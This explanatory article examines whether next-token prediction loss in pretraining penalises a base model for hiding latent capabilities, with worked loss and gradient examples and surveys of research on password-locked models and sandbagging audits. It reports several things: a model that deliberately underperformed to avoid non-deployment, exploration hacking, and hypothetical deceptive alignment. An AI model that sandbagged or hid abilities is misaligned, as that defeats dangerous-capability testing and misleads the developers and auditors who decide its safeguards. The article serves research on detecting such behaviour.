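# Why per-token prediction loss penalises a pretrained model for concealing capabilities

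## What would it mean for a pretrained language model to conceal a capability?

A large language model is a computer program that reads text and gives a probability to every possible next piece of it. Its predictions depend on its weights, which in current models are billions of numbers that developers set by training. Pretraining is the first and largest phase of training, in which the model learns to predict a huge body of existing text such as web pages, books and code. A model that has only been pretrained is called a base model. Later phases turn it into an assistant that follows instructions.

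Developers and outside auditors test what these models can do, including whether they have dangerous abilities. If a model did badly on purpose, such a test would miss the ability. Some researchers in AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems pursue the aims their developers intend, argue that pretraining, at least, cannot reward deliberate failure, because it scores the model on every word and withholding an answer immediately worsens the score. To judge that argument, we need to know something about how the scoring works and to define "conceal" in a way that does not assume the answer.

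### Pretraining on one small text

A page of school exercises might contain the line, "Which gas forms when zinc reacts with hydrochloric acid? Hydrogen." Software cuts the line into tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary of tens of thousands. We assume here that "Hydrogen" is a single token. After the question mark, the model assigns a probability to every token in the vocabulary. It might give 0.6 to "Hydrogen" and 0.1 to "Chlorine", and divide the rest among the other tokens, including "The", which could begin a full-sentence answer.

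The prediction loss at that position is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. With 0.6 on "Hydrogen" the loss is −ln 0.6, or about 0.51. With 0.01 it would be about 4.6, and with certainty it would be zero. The probabilities of the wrong tokens matter only through what they take away from the right one. Over a text of T tokens, w₁ to w_T, the loss is the average

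L = −(1/T) Σₜ ln p(wₜ | w₁, …, wₜ₋₁),

which textbooks call the cross-entropy. Every token gets its own score, so the loss is a dense signal.

Suppose the exercise page continues: "Hydrogen. The zinc displaces it from the acid." Even if the model had favoured "Chlorine", it predicts the second sentence from a context that contains "Hydrogen", because pretraining conditions on the recorded text and never on the model's own guesses. This is called teacher forcing. In ordinary use, by contrast, each token the model generates joins the text from which it predicts the next one, as Wollowski (2024) describes in *Large Language Models*.

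Training changes the model through gradient steps. In each step, the training software computes whether slightly increasing each weight would raise or lower the loss, then shifts all the weights a little in the direction that lowers it. Training averages the loss over a batch of texts because steps on single texts would make the weights fluctuate. After a step on a batch that includes the zinc exercise, the model will normally give "Hydrogen" a bit more probability there and in similar places. The size and direction of the step depend on how the weights affect the loss, so the calculation is the same whether the probability was low through ignorance or for some other reason.

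### What developers do after pretraining

Supervised fine-tuning continues training with the same prediction loss on different text. A developer chooses examples of good performance, called demonstrations, such as a few hundred chemistry questions with correct, well-explained answers, and takes further gradient steps on them.

In reinforcement learning, by contrast, the model writes its own answer to the zinc question, and a grader (a person or a program) gives the whole answer one score. Training then makes high-scoring answers more probable. In the simplest version that Redwood Research's *Misalignment and Strategic Underperformance* describes, the developer samples many answers to a question and fine-tunes the model on the best of them. The reward is sparse because an output that may run to thousands of tokens gets a single number, and only outputs the model happened to produce are scored.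 If no sampled answer mentions hydrogen, training can't reinforce mentioning it. A model could in principle exploit this by avoiding answers that would be rewarded, which Redwood calls exploration hacking.

### Capability, concealment and sandbagging

One correct answer is weak evidence of a capability, because a model that replied "hydrogen" to every question about gases would get the zinc exercise right without knowing any chemistry. *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues, 2024) therefore says that a model *exhibits* a capability when it gives high-quality responses across a set of inputs representative of the task. The model *possesses* the capability if it does so under some reasonable prompt, meaning one that does not itself supply the ability. In the paper's example of translating single French words into English, a prompt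 that asks the model to imitate a professional translator is reasonable, but one that contains a French–English dictionary is not. If a reasonable prompt would elicit the capability but the tester does not know that prompt, the capability is hidden from that tester. The paper accepts that this makes it hard to show that a model *lacks* a capability, since the right prompt may be hard to find.

Their definition excludes abilities that need a little fine-tuning to appear. The term latent capability includes them, because it covers anything a model could do with little or no further learning but does not show in a given context. Elicitation means getting the model to show such a capability, by prompting or by further training.

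From here on, concealment means a model's failure to show a latent capability in a context that calls for it, whatever the cause. Context matters a great deal for base models because they continue documents. A bare chemistry question may well read like the first item on an exam paper, in which case a model that continues with a second question isn't concealing anything. A worked solution in a textbook calls for good chemistry, but a story in which a small child guesses at the answer does not.

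A model can conceal a capability without intending to. It may not even represent the fact that it can do the task. Greenblatt and colleagues cite a finding by other researchers that some language models gave worse answers to users who introduced themselves as uneducated, which can be explained without assuming the models planned it. Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, point out that developers could make a model underperform by mistake, for instance if a shallow attempt to make it unlearn something dangerous suppresses the behaviour but leaves the knowledge in place.

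Sandbagging is the deliberate case, in which the model underperforms because of what its performance would lead to. *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025) describes two experiments classed as sandbagging. In one, researchers instructed a model to answer wrongly whenever a correct answer might provide dangerous information, and it did so on questions that it answered correctly under other instructions. In the other, a model was given the goal of advancing mathematical research and told that it would not be deployed if it got more than half of its answers right. It did worse than it did without this notice, and it wrote in its reasoning that it needed to underperform. The second experiment is a much better illustration, because the behaviour in the first could be simple obedience. Both models were acting on instructions, a behaviour that developers mostly train into a model after pretraining.

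Researchers use the term "sandbagging" loosely. Taylor and colleagues define it as a model concealing its true capabilities, and the models in their experiments underperform because the researchers trained them to, which requires no strategic reasoning. It helps to keep the narrower sense, deliberate underperformance, separate from accidental underperformance, because an argument against one could fail against the other.

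Redwood Research also distinguishes a model that hides a latent capability from one that does not live up to its potential. The first model has learned that zinc and hydrochloric acid give hydrogen, but it answers "chlorine". The second has somehow avoided learning the reaction, so nobody can elicit that knowledge and the model cannot use it later. Redwood usually means the first case by "sandbagging". The question about pretraining also concerns the first case, although the loss on the zinc exercise would be the same in both.

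### When "capable" makes the claim empty

Claims that training removes sandbagging can be circular, depending on how they define "capable". One such claim is that a developer can train a model to do anything it is capable of doing. If "capable" means that a short run of fine-tuning would get the model to do the task, this claim means only that fine-tuning can get a model to do whatever fine-tuning can get it to do, which no experiment could disprove.

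A very broad definition has the opposite problem. Suppose a model counts as capable of a task if any method, even one not yet invented, could get the same weights to do it. The claim is then almost certainly false for mundane reasons, since a tester may give up on a model after a month and someone else may succeed the following week with a better prompt. It can also be unclear whether fine-tuning elicited an ability or taught it. If $1,000 of fine-tuning brings a model to 50% on a task and $1 million brings it to 95%, the scores alone don't show which of these the larger run did.

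The definition of latent capability given above also mentions further learning, so the same objection applies to it. The objection can be answered because the claim under examination is about pretraining, while the evidence for a latent capability comes from another reasonable prompt or from a brief later training run whose examples contain too little information to teach the task. For example, a base model might fail the zinc exercise and others like it, in contexts that plainly call for the answers. A developer then fine-tunes it on a hundred demonstrations about organic chemistry, none of which involves a metal or an acid, and it begins to answer the failed questions correctly. The model must have learned those reactions before fine-tuning, so pretraining would have left a concealed capability in place. The definition allows for such a model, and whether any exist is a question of fact.

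Testing whether fine-tuning can recover a concealed capability requires separate evidence that the capability exists. Otherwise, the claim that fine-tuning recovers it would be true by definition. Password-locked models provide that evidence. Greenblatt and colleagues trained a model to imitate a strong model when the prompt contains a password and a weak one when it doesn't, so entering the password shows that the model has the ability. They then tested whether fine-tuning could recover the ability without the password. Training on high-quality demonstrations brought performance close to the password level on most of the tasks, but performance stayed well short on one, which was explaining what was wrong with a piece of code.

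The word "little" in "little or no further learning" is still vague. A limit of about a thousand examples seems sensible for most tasks, though any such number is a convention.

### The argument in two strengths

When the training text contains a question followed by the right answer, a model that could have predicted the answer but puts its probability elsewhere has a higher loss at that token. The next gradient step then adjusts the weights to make the answer more likely. This argument can be taken to support a weak conclusion, that pretraining never rewards concealment on the text it scores, or a strong one, that a base model shows every capability it has wherever the context calls for it.

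The weak form describes only the direction in which the loss pushes a model, and it follows closely from how the loss is calculated. The strong form describes the result of that pressure after finite training on finite text. The weak form could hold for a model while the strong form fails, for example if the model picked up an ability as a by-product of learning other things and no training document ever called for it. The strong form is therefore an empirical claim about trained networks and needs much more support.

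How much of the argument holds matters to anyone who infers what a model can do from its scores. Developers use dangerous-capability tests to decide when to apply stricter safety plans. Taylor and colleagues warn that a model that conceals what it can do may go into use with fewer safeguards than it needs. A model may fail a test because it cannot do the task or because it did not show that it can. If the strong form were true, a tester with a base model could rule out the second explanation if the model still failed in a context that properly called for the ability. If only the weak form is true, the tester can conclude only that pretraining did not favour concealment on the text it scored. Concealment could still come from later phases of training or occur in cases that text did not cover.

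The two explanations are hard to tell apart by testing alone. Taylor and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute, FAR.AI and Anthropic ran a game in which one team built five models, two of them password-locked to underperform, and another team had to identify those two. The second team had 160 person-hours to read transcripts, try prompts and examine the models' internal activity. It classified only one model correctly and labelled all three harmless models as sandbaggers. After a further 80 hours, with permission to train the models, it classified two correctly.

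Training on a single correct demonstration from the test in question fully restored the hidden performance in both underperforming models. But the same treatment sometimes raised the scores of harmless models too, so a jump after fine-tuning does not prove that a model was sandbagging. Since one demonstration can hardly teach a subject, the harmless models that improved had probably been unintentionally failing to show something they could already do. This suggests that accidental concealment, as defined above, may be fairly common in models that have been through later training. The game does not show how often deliberate concealment arises by itself, because its underperforming models were directly trained to underperform. They also started from Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, which was already well past pretraining.

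## How does the prediction loss penalise a withheld answer?

Withholding an answer raises a model's loss only when the text goes on to give that answer, so the average increase depends on how often the text does so.

### The expected loss at one position

Let q(v) be the probability that the text continues with token v after a given context, and let p(v) be the probability that the model gives to v. When the next token turns out to be v, the loss is −ln p(v). The expected loss weights each possible token by how often it occurs:

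expected loss = −Σᵥ q(v) ln p(v).

We can split this into two parts:

−Σᵥ q(v) ln p(v) = −Σᵥ q(v) ln q(v) + Σᵥ q(v) ln [q(v)/p(v)].

The term −Σᵥ q(v) ln q(v) is the entropy of the next token. It measures how unpredictable the text is at this point, and the model cannot change it. The term containing the ratio q(v)/p(v) is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, KL(q‖p), between the text's distribution and the model's. It is the excess loss the model incurs because its probabilities differ from the true ones.

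The excess can't be negative. For any positive x, ln x ≤ x − 1, with equality only at x = 1. Setting x = p(v)/q(v) gives

−KL(q‖p) = Σᵥ q(v) ln [p(v)/q(v)] ≤ Σᵥ [p(v) − q(v)] ≤ 0,

where the sums run over the tokens that can actually occur. Equality requires p(v) = q(v) for every token, so the expected loss is lowest only when the model's probabilities match the text's.

Statisticians call a scoring rule with this property strictly proper. Shao, Meng and colleagues (2024), in *Language Generation with Strictly Proper Scoring Rules*, define a rule as proper if no forecast has a better expected score than the true probabilities, and as strictly proper if every other forecast has a worse one. Many natural scores are not strictly proper. If training counted only whether the model's top choice was right, a model that gave the more likely of two answers 0.51 would score as well as one that gave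 it 0.9, so partial concealment would not be penalised. If the score were simply the probability on the recorded token, the model would get the best expected score by putting all its probability on the more likely answer.

Other strictly proper scoring rules would also penalise concealment, but developers use the logarithmic score because it is practical. Shao and colleagues explain that it is the only proper rule that depends solely on the probability of the token that occurred, which makes it workable for whole texts, where the number of possible sequences is enormous. They also show that the loss over a whole text is lowest only when the model matches the true probabilities at every position.

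Few contexts longer than a couple of sentences occur twice, even in a huge body of text, so nobody could measure q(v) by counting. Here q(v) describes the process by which people produce such texts, and each recorded token is one draw from that process. In *When Does Optimizing a Proper Loss Yield Calibration?*, Błasiok, Gopalan and colleagues (2023) consider it reasonable to treat the training loss as the loss on the process itself when a model passes only once over a massive dataset, as many language models do.

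### What concealment costs in a 90/10 case

Suppose that laboratory notebooks describe a test on an unknown salt and then name the salt. After one particular description, the text continues with answer A 90% of the time and with answer B 10% of the time, because the test does not fully separate the two. Each answer is a single token. A model that has learned these frequencies and shows what it has learned gives 0.9 to A and 0.1 to B, and its expected loss is

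−0.9 ln 0.9 − 0.1 ln 0.1 ≈ 0.325 nats.

Loss is measured in nats when the logarithm is natural. The entropy at this position is 0.325 nats, so no model can achieve a lower average loss.

Now take a model that has learned the same frequencies but conceals them, giving 0.05 to A and 0.95 to B. Its expected loss is

−0.9 ln 0.05 − 0.1 ln 0.95 ≈ 2.701 nats.

The penalty for concealment is the difference of 2.376 nats, which is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. This means the concealing model gives the recorded token a probability about eleven times lower, in the geometric mean.

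### How the penalty turns into a correction

Training acts on the slope of the loss, so the size of the penalty matters less than how the loss changes when the model changes. The last layer of the network produces a raw score for every token in the vocabulary, called a logit and written z(v) here. The softmax function converts logits into probabilities:

p(v) = exp z(v) / Σᵤ exp z(u).

Substituting this into the expected loss gives

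expected loss = −Σᵥ q(v) z(v) + ln Σᵤ exp z(u).

We differentiate with respect to A's logit. The first term contributes −q(A). The second contributes exp z(A) divided by the sum of all the exponentials, which is p(A). The gradient is therefore

p(A) − q(A),

the probability given minus the true frequency. For the concealing model this is 0.05 − 0.9 = −0.85. Gradient descent moves against the gradient, so it raises A's logit.

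Each notebook records either A or B, with A in 90% of them and B in 10%. The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) describes the gradient for a single example as the difference between the model's probability and what happened. If the model gives A a probability of 0.05, the gradient for A is 0.05 − 1 = −0.95 when a notebook records A and 0.05 − 0 = +0.05 when it records B. The average gradient is therefore 0.9 × (−0.95) + 0.1 × 0.05 = −0.85.

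The table gives the expected loss and the gradient for other degrees of concealment, and for one model that is too confident in A.

| Probability given to A | Expected loss (nats) | Excess loss (nats) | Gradient on A's logit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.470 | 0.144 | +0.09 |
| 0.9 | 0.325 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.7 | 0.441 | 0.116 | −0.2 |
| 0.5 | 0.693 | 0.368 | −0.4 |
| 0.2 | 1.471 | 1.146 | −0.7 |
| 0.05 | 2.701 | 2.376 | −0.85 |
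| 0.001 | 6.217 | 5.892 | −0.899 |

The correction grows as the model conceals more, but it levels off. The loss rises without limit as the probability of A approaches zero, while the gradient on the logit never goes below −0.9. The top row has the opposite sign because a probability of 0.99 for A is higher than the text supports, so training will lower it.

If training could adjust the two logits directly, with a step size of 0.1, the first step would raise the concealing model's probability on A from 0.05 to about 0.059. It would pass 0.5 after a little over twenty steps. Real training adjusts weights, which affect the logits of many tokens in many contexts, but the error at the output still determines the gradients those weights receive. *Multi-Token Prediction Done Right* (2026) derives the gradient on the network's last internal state as the difference between the model's probabilities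 and the recorded token, multiplied by the weights of the output layer. Earlier layers receive their gradients from there. The error therefore reaches any weights that suppress A in the same way as it reaches weights that encode a mistake about salts.

The gradient on A's logit stays large even when the model would almost never produce A, whereas a reward for sampled answers has no effect on an answer that is never sampled. *Diversity or Precision?* (2025) shows this by rewriting the gradient of the prediction loss as that of a reward for the recorded token, divided by the token's probability.

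### What teacher forcing adds

Under teacher forcing, the software scores the notebook's A even if the model would have answered B. The model therefore can't steer the text away from the subject it is hiding or prevent the correction, whatever it predicts.

Excess losses also add up across tokens, so mild concealment over a long passage can add more loss than a flat wrong answer. Suppose the next 50 tokens of the notebook explain how the test distinguishes A from B. If a model hides its knowledge of chemistry well enough that its excess loss is only 0.1 nats per token, the total is still 5 nats, about twice the penalty for withholding the answer itself.

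Teacher forcing can also fail to teach a model to plan, as *The pitfalls of next-token prediction* (Bachmann and Nagarajan, 2024) points out. Suppose a text shows a maze and then lists the route through it. Finding the first turn may require planning the whole route, but once the text has supplied that turn, the model may be able to predict the rest by tracing the corridor. Only one token per text would then train the model to plan. According to *Looking beyond the next token* (2025), the model learns the easy later tokens from the prefix it has seen, and the early, decisive token gets too little gradient signal for the model to learn this skill.

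This matters much more for learning an ability than for revealing one. A model that could already plan the route but hid it would receive the full gradient at the first turn, and could respond without learning to plan. A model that had never learned to plan might keep getting that turn wrong throughout training. It would then have no planning ability to conceal, though a tester would see the same wrong turn from both models.

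### When the affected tokens are rare

Most abilities matter for only a small share of tokens. Suppose the concealment in the 90/10 example affects one token in a million. An extra 2.376 nats of loss on each affected token then raises the average loss over all the text by about 2.4 millionths of a nat. A developer could not see this increase on the loss curve.

Training corrects the weights even when the effect on the average loss is too small to notice. If one token in a million is affected, a training run of 10 trillion tokens includes 10 million of them, and each contributes its own gradient. Averaging over a batch makes each contribution tiny, but in expectation they all point the same way.

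The 10 million corrections can add up only if they act on the same mechanism. If one mechanism suppresses the model's knowledge of salts in general, every affected notebook contributes to correcting it, and a single change to it would repair all the answers. If the affected tokens are instead 10 million unrelated facts, each fact gets only one correction, so the total matters little. Training therefore acts more strongly on a broad policy of concealment than on a collection of isolated gaps.

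Noise could still outweigh even a large number of corrections if the affected tokens are rare enough. As a crude estimate, suppose that each of the 10 trillion tokens also moves A's logit at random by up to one unit, in the same units as the gradient. The sum of independent random changes grows with the square root of their number, so it would reach about 3 million units at most. If the model kept concealing, the consistent push from the corrections would total 8.5 million units. If only one token in 10 million were affected, the push would be 850,000 units, and the noise could hide it. This estimate is probably too pessimistic, because most text has little effect on this logit and training also corrects random drift.

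### Finite capacity and the order of learning

A model of limited size can't store everything its training text would teach it. In *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition*, Gu, Lyu and colleagues (2025) trained models on ordinary web text mixed with biographies of invented people. When biographies made up 20% of the text, a model with 70 million weights recalled almost none of them, even after each had appeared about 3,000 times. Its recall began to rise when the share of biographies exceeded roughly 30%. The same kind of threshold appeared when the researchers replaced the biographies with exercises on calculating the slope of a line.

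Gu and colleagues explain this by comparing the model to someone packing a knapsack. A model with limited capacity does best to use each unit where it reduces the total loss most, so material that is too rare gets no capacity, however long training lasts. This frequency threshold is lower for larger models. The finding limits what we can infer from 10 million corrections, because thousands of consistent corrections to each biography had almost no effect in the small model.

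But these models had never stored the biographies, so they were not concealing them. A model with a latent capability has already used capacity to store the knowledge. Letting that knowledge reach the output may take very little more capacity, and a mechanism to suppress it would also take some. The knapsack argument would apply to concealment mainly if each rare context needed its own separate connection to the stored knowledge. Training might then leave out a connection worth 2.4 millionths of a nat and use the capacity for something more useful.

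The corrections also take effect unevenly over time. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Smooth Scaling Laws Hide Stepwise Token Learning*, tracked the loss on individual tokens while training a model with 1.5 billion weights on 300 billion tokens. The loss on a typical token stayed high, fell over a short stretch of training, and then levelled off. Tokens differed mainly in when the loss fell, and for some it never did, but the average over all tokens declined smoothly. A token's loss also fell at similar times in runs with different random seeds, which suggests that the timing depends more on the structure of the text than on noise.

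While the loss is on its high plateau, the model gives the recorded token little probability, so by the formula above the gradient on that token's logit stays large. This gradient can persist for a long time without visibly lowering the loss, presumably because the network has not yet formed the features needed to predict the token. A concealing model already has those features, so its plateau would probably be much shorter, though Wang and colleagues did not study such a case.

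When a model acquires an ability late in training, less training remains to remove any concealment of it. *What Do Language Models Learn and When?* (Liu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) tested saved intermediate versions of nine models from four families on 91 simple tasks. The models acquired the tasks in much the same order, with an average rank correlation of 0.81, where 1 means identical orders. Copying came first, and multistep arithmetic and more complex reasoning came towards the end. If an ability emerges after 90% of a 10-trillion-token run, the 10 million corrections fall to one million.

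Liu and colleagues also found that composite tasks mostly emerge after their components. One of their composites turns a verb into its "-ing" form and then capitalises it. By analogy, deliberate concealment should emerge later than the ability it hides, because it requires both that ability and a way to suppress it. By then, the loss would have been strengthening the open use of the ability for some time. However, results from chains of simple operations are weak evidence for a claim about strategic behaviour.

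A model can also get stuck on a shortcut. *Pretraining Data Statistics Shape the Phases of Learning Entity Comparison* (2026) examines questions such as whether France or Brazil is larger. A model that picks the country it has seen more often, or the one the question names first, wrongly answers France. With too few examples of the task, the models developed the frequency shortcut, replaced it with the position shortcut, and learned nothing further, even though the loss kept penalising their wrong answers. If such a model had also stored the areas of both countries from other texts, it would be concealing that knowledge by accident, and training would have opposed the concealment without removing it.

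The number of times a fact appears in training also doesn't determine whether a model learns it. *LMEnt* (2025) compared how often facts appeared in stretches of 20,000 training steps with what the model could answer before and after each stretch. The model learned roughly 8% of the facts that appeared between one and ten times, and forgot roughly 5% of those that appeared more than a thousand times. The paper counted a fact as learned if the model answered at least one question about it correctly, so some of the "forgotten" facts may have remained in the weights.

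### Whether the loss removes concealment

The derivation shows that the loss does not reward concealment, provided that the hidden ability helps predict the text. If a model could have given probabilities r(v) but gives p(v), its expected loss changes by Σᵥ q(v) ln [r(v)/p(v)], which is positive whenever r predicts the text better than p. But a model whose chemistry was wrong, and put 0.9 on B, would *lower* its expected loss from 2.083 to 0.693 by concealing that answer and giving an even split instead. The loss always measures predictions against the text that people wrote, including their mistakes, as Yudkowsky (2023) emphasises in *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators*.

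The loss formula has no term for a model's motives. In *Conditioning Predictive Models*, Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues (2023) observe that a model with a goal other than prediction has two options during pretraining. It can pursue that goal at the expense of its predictions, which the loss penalises, or it can predict well as a means to its goal. If it predicts well, it conceals none of its predictive ability on the training text, and its loss doesn't distinguish it from an honest predictor.

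The claim that the loss pushes against concealment is also sound, with some qualifications. The gradient on A's logit is nonzero whenever the model's probability for A differs from the true frequency. This gradient reaches the weights only if some weight affects A's logit relative to the others, which is hard to avoid in a real network. But each step adds up the gradients from every token in the batch. If the other tokens' gradients on the same weights are larger and point in the opposite direction, the step may reduce the probability of A even though training on the notebook alone would have raised it.

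The mathematics does not guarantee that the loss *removes* concealment. The minimum at p = q is taken over all possible probabilities, and no actual model can produce all of them. Błasiok and colleagues give an example with two equally common classes of numbers. Class 0 is spread evenly from −3 to 1, and class 1 from −1 to 3. The true probability of class 1 is therefore zero below −1, one half between −1 and 1, and one above 1. Logistic regression can only fit a smooth S-shaped curve to these steps. Even the curve with the lowest loss gives wrong probabilities, and further training can't improve it.

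Language models are far more flexible, so the question is whether training leaves them with errors that would be easy to fix. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues, 2025) assumes that pretraining will already have made most changes that are easy for the model to learn and would lower its loss. It proves that a model with no easy improvements of a certain kind left is calibrated, meaning that answers it gives with 70% confidence are right about 70% of the time. The paper does not prove that pretraining produces such models, although earlier proofs by Błasiok and others support weaker versions of this assumption.

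Their experiments fit the assumption. They sampled repeated answers to each question from models with 0.5 billion to 70 billion parameters, grouped answers with the same meaning, and used the largest group's share as the model's confidence. Base models that answered in a word or a sentence were well calibrated on four sets of questions, but instruction-tuned models often weren't. If the base models had widely concealed answers as in the 90/10 example, their confident answers would usually have been wrong.

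Feigned ignorance would be harder to detect with a calibration test. A model that assigned 50% probability to "true" on every true-or-false question would be perfectly calibrated if half the statements were true, even if it could predict the answers more accurately. The loss would still penalise it, by an average of 0.368 nats per question if its concealed information justified 90% confidence.

A latent capability is one that little or no further learning would bring out, so revealing it looks like an easy improvement that pretraining should already have made. This is a good reason to expect little concealment in a base model on common kinds of text, but a much weaker one on rare kinds. Nakkiran and colleagues need the assumption that pretraining has made such improvements to hold separately on each set of questions, which they find plausible if similar material makes up a reasonably large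 part of the training text. A model can be very close to the lowest achievable loss overall and still perform badly on a small part of the text. If its average loss were 0.00001 nats per token above that minimum, it could still conceal capabilities as severely as in the 90/10 example on about four tokens in every million.

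## Could a model gain later by underperforming now?

Sandbagging is deliberate, so a model would have a reason to do it only if withholding an answer brought a later benefit that outweighed the immediate penalty. In pretraining, what happens at one token can affect the future in only two ways. The model's computation there can help it predict later tokens in the same text, and the loss there changes the weights.

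### The case that pretraining offers no later benefit

Researchers mostly discuss this question in connection with deceptive alignment. In this hypothetical case, a model has a goal its developers did not intend and cooperates during training so that it can pursue that goal once oversight ends. The goal would have to extend beyond training, and the model would have to know that it is in training, which researchers call situational awareness.

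Sceptics argue that pretraining is very unlikely to teach a model to underperform now for a later gain. They reason that the model's prediction for one token does not affect the score of its prediction for the next, so gradient descent does not favour sacrificing accuracy on the current token to improve accuracy on a later one.

They also point out that gradient descent works in small steps, each depending only on the current batch. Suppose a model has acquired a goal other than prediction that concerns only the near future. Extending the goal slightly further ahead would not make years of cooperation worthwhile, but it would compete with accurate prediction now. The loss would rise a little, and the next step would reverse the change.

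Long-term goals and situational awareness also depend on each other. Let g be how far ahead the goal reaches and s be how much the model knows about its situation, and suppose that deception lowers the loss by g × s. The slope of this benefit with respect to g is s, so training doesn't push a model with no awareness towards a longer goal. Likewise, it doesn't push a model without a long-term goal towards awareness. The formula is favourable to deception, because even a slightly longer goal lowers the loss immediately if the model has any awareness. The sceptics think a goal would have to reach past the end of oversight before it lowered the loss at all.

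The model would also have to wait a long time. A training run on 10 trillion tokens in batches of 4 million takes 2.5 million steps, so a model that formed a hidden goal halfway through would have another 1.25 million steps to go, followed by fine-tuning. It would have to value what it could do after fine-tuning more than anything it could achieve before then.

This argument is even stronger against sandbagging than against deceptive alignment in general, because the loss penalises withheld answers but not a hidden goal that leaves the predictions accurate. If a model had some reason to hide its knowledge of chemistry from testers later, it would do better to predict chemistry accurately throughout pretraining.

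### Would deceptive alignment begin in pretraining?

Some alignment researchers reply that a model found to be deceptively aligned after fine-tuning most likely became so during pretraining. "Predict tokens well" and "predict the fine-tuning tokens well" are very similar aims, so a model that finished pretraining with the first would probably move quickly to the second. Starting to reason about how to get through training to serve another goal would be a much bigger change, and it is hard to see why fine-tuning would be more likely than pretraining to cause it. On this view, pretraining could produce long-term goals because they lead to good predictions through deception. The deceptive model might even be simpler than one that works as intended.

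The sceptics answer that a model aware of its situation would surely also understand that training rewards next-token prediction. Gradient descent could then make prediction the model's goal, which seems a simpler change than making some other goal longer-term. A related argument is that training is less likely to settle on a faulty substitute for "predict the text" because that objective is so simple. This does little to separate pretraining from fine-tuning, since "produce outputs that get high ratings" is also simple to specify.

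Fine-tuning may also differ in what it teaches a model about itself. A model that only predicts recorded text never observes the consequences of its own outputs, so it might not learn much about its own role until later training. It must still learn about cause and effect in general, since pretraining evidently teaches models enough about the world to make later training far more effective. But its knowledge of itself could remain poor.

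The claim that deceptive alignment would begin in pretraining compares two stages of training, so it could be correct even if deceptive alignment were extremely rare in both. It suggests that a base model might already have a reason to fail later tests, but it doesn't imply that the model would do badly on its training text, since the proposed mechanism works through good predictions.

### What base models know about their situation

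The sceptics say most web text contains no clue that its reader is a language model, and that knowing this wouldn't help the model predict the next word. Berglund, Stickland and colleagues (2023) take a more open view in *Taken out of context*. They call a model situationally aware if it knows in technical detail how developers build and test models like itself, can recognise which stage of that process it is in, and knows that these facts apply to itself. They judged that base models at the level of GPT-3, released in 2020, had weak situational awareness at best and did not meet the last two conditions.

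Berglund and colleagues nevertheless thought that situational awareness could emerge from pretraining alone. Training text includes papers, code and social media posts about language models, and as models grow they represent the world in more detail. These representations might come to include the model's own identity and the company that made it. Berglund and colleagues were unsure whether this knowledge would improve next-word prediction, but thought it might develop either way.

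Their experiments tested whether a base model can act on a fact from its training text without a reminder in the prompt. A model would need this ability to use what it had read about training and testing. The researchers fine-tuned base models on descriptions of seven invented chatbots, such as "The Pangolin chatbot answers in German", without any examples of the chatbots at work. They then asked a model how Pangolin would answer a question about the weather, and checked whether it replied in German. Models failed when the training text repeated each description in the same words. When the text included 300 paraphrases of each description, models often succeeded, and larger ones did better.

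More recently, *As a Language Model* (2026) compared base models with instruction-tuned ones, and its results support the view that later training strengthens a model's self-knowledge but does not create it. The claim that pretraining gives a model no self-knowledge therefore seems too strong. However, a model that can report facts about itself may still be unable to recognise, while predicting an ordinary web page, that a gradient step will follow. The page looks the same when a tester shows it to the finished model. A base model might treat every document as training text, but then it would have no reason to behave differently in a test.

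In the formula above, s may rise above zero as a by-product of learning to predict text about AI. That removes one obstacle to a longer-term goal, but training pushes the model towards such a goal only if deception would lower the loss. If the model already predicts the text as well as it can, deception cannot lower the loss further. The argument against later benefits therefore depends mainly on the difficulty of acquiring a long-term goal, and much less on the model's ignorance.

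### Trading accuracy between positions

The sceptics' first step needs correcting because the calculations behind successive predictions are connected, even though one prediction does not enter the score of the next. A transformer, the architecture that most language models use, processes text through a stack of layers. Each layer produces a list of numbers for every token, called a hidden state, and a mechanism called attention lets the calculations at later tokens use the hidden states of earlier ones. The loss at a later token therefore depends partly on what the model calculated at earlier ones.

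Wu, Morris and Levine (2024), in *Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?*, write this out by imagining a separate copy of the weights, θᵢ, at each position i. If ℓⱼ is the expected loss at position j, the full gradient is

Σᵢ Σⱼ≥ᵢ ∂ℓⱼ/∂θᵢ.

The terms with j = i reward calculations that help predict the next token. The terms with j > i reward calculations at position i that help with later predictions, even if they take capacity away from predicting the next token. Wu and colleagues call the result pre-caching. Their alternative explanation, "breadcrumbs", is that the features that best predict the next token also happen to help predict later ones, so the model prepares for later tokens without getting worse at predicting the next one.

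To separate the two explanations, they used myopic training, which drops the terms with j > i. A myopic model can still read earlier hidden states, but training never adjusts those states to improve later predictions. They first tried this on an artificial task in which a two-layer model received random numbers. At most positions it only had to repeat the current number, but occasionally it had to add up a sine function of each of the previous ten. Calculating the sines in advance makes the sum much easier.

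The ordinarily trained model learned to do so even when the sum was needed at only one position in a hundred and about 90% of the sines it calculated were never used. Its loss was 0.096, compared with 1.10 for the myopic model and 1.26 for always answering zero.

On natural language the difference was much smaller. Wu and colleagues trained versions of GPT-2 with 124 million weights on 4.6 million text sequences of 64 tokens each:

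| Model | Loss (nats per token) |
|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 3.28 |
| Myopic training | 3.40 |
| Cannot read earlier positions | 5.33 |
| Optimised only for the current token, using hidden states from the ordinary model | 3.26 |

The myopic model kept about 94% of the benefit of reading earlier text, which supports the breadcrumbs hypothesis. The last row is the most relevant to concealment. It shows the result for a separate model that read the ordinary model's earlier hidden states and could use all its own computation to predict the current token. Its loss was only 0.02 nats lower than the ordinary model's, so by this measure the ordinary model gives up very little accuracy on the current token to help predict later ones. But this is an average, and an extra loss of about 2.4 nats on one token in 120 could produce the same figure.

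On longer texts from books, the ordinary model also lost some accuracy on the first tokens and gained accuracy on later ones. The myopic model predicted the first tokens better, then fell behind because its earlier calculations had not prepared anything for later tokens. The gap between the two kinds of training also widened with size in the Pythia family, from 70 million weights to 2.8 billion. The researchers switched those models to myopic training after ordinary pretraining, so some of the gap may reflect the difficulty of adapting to the change.

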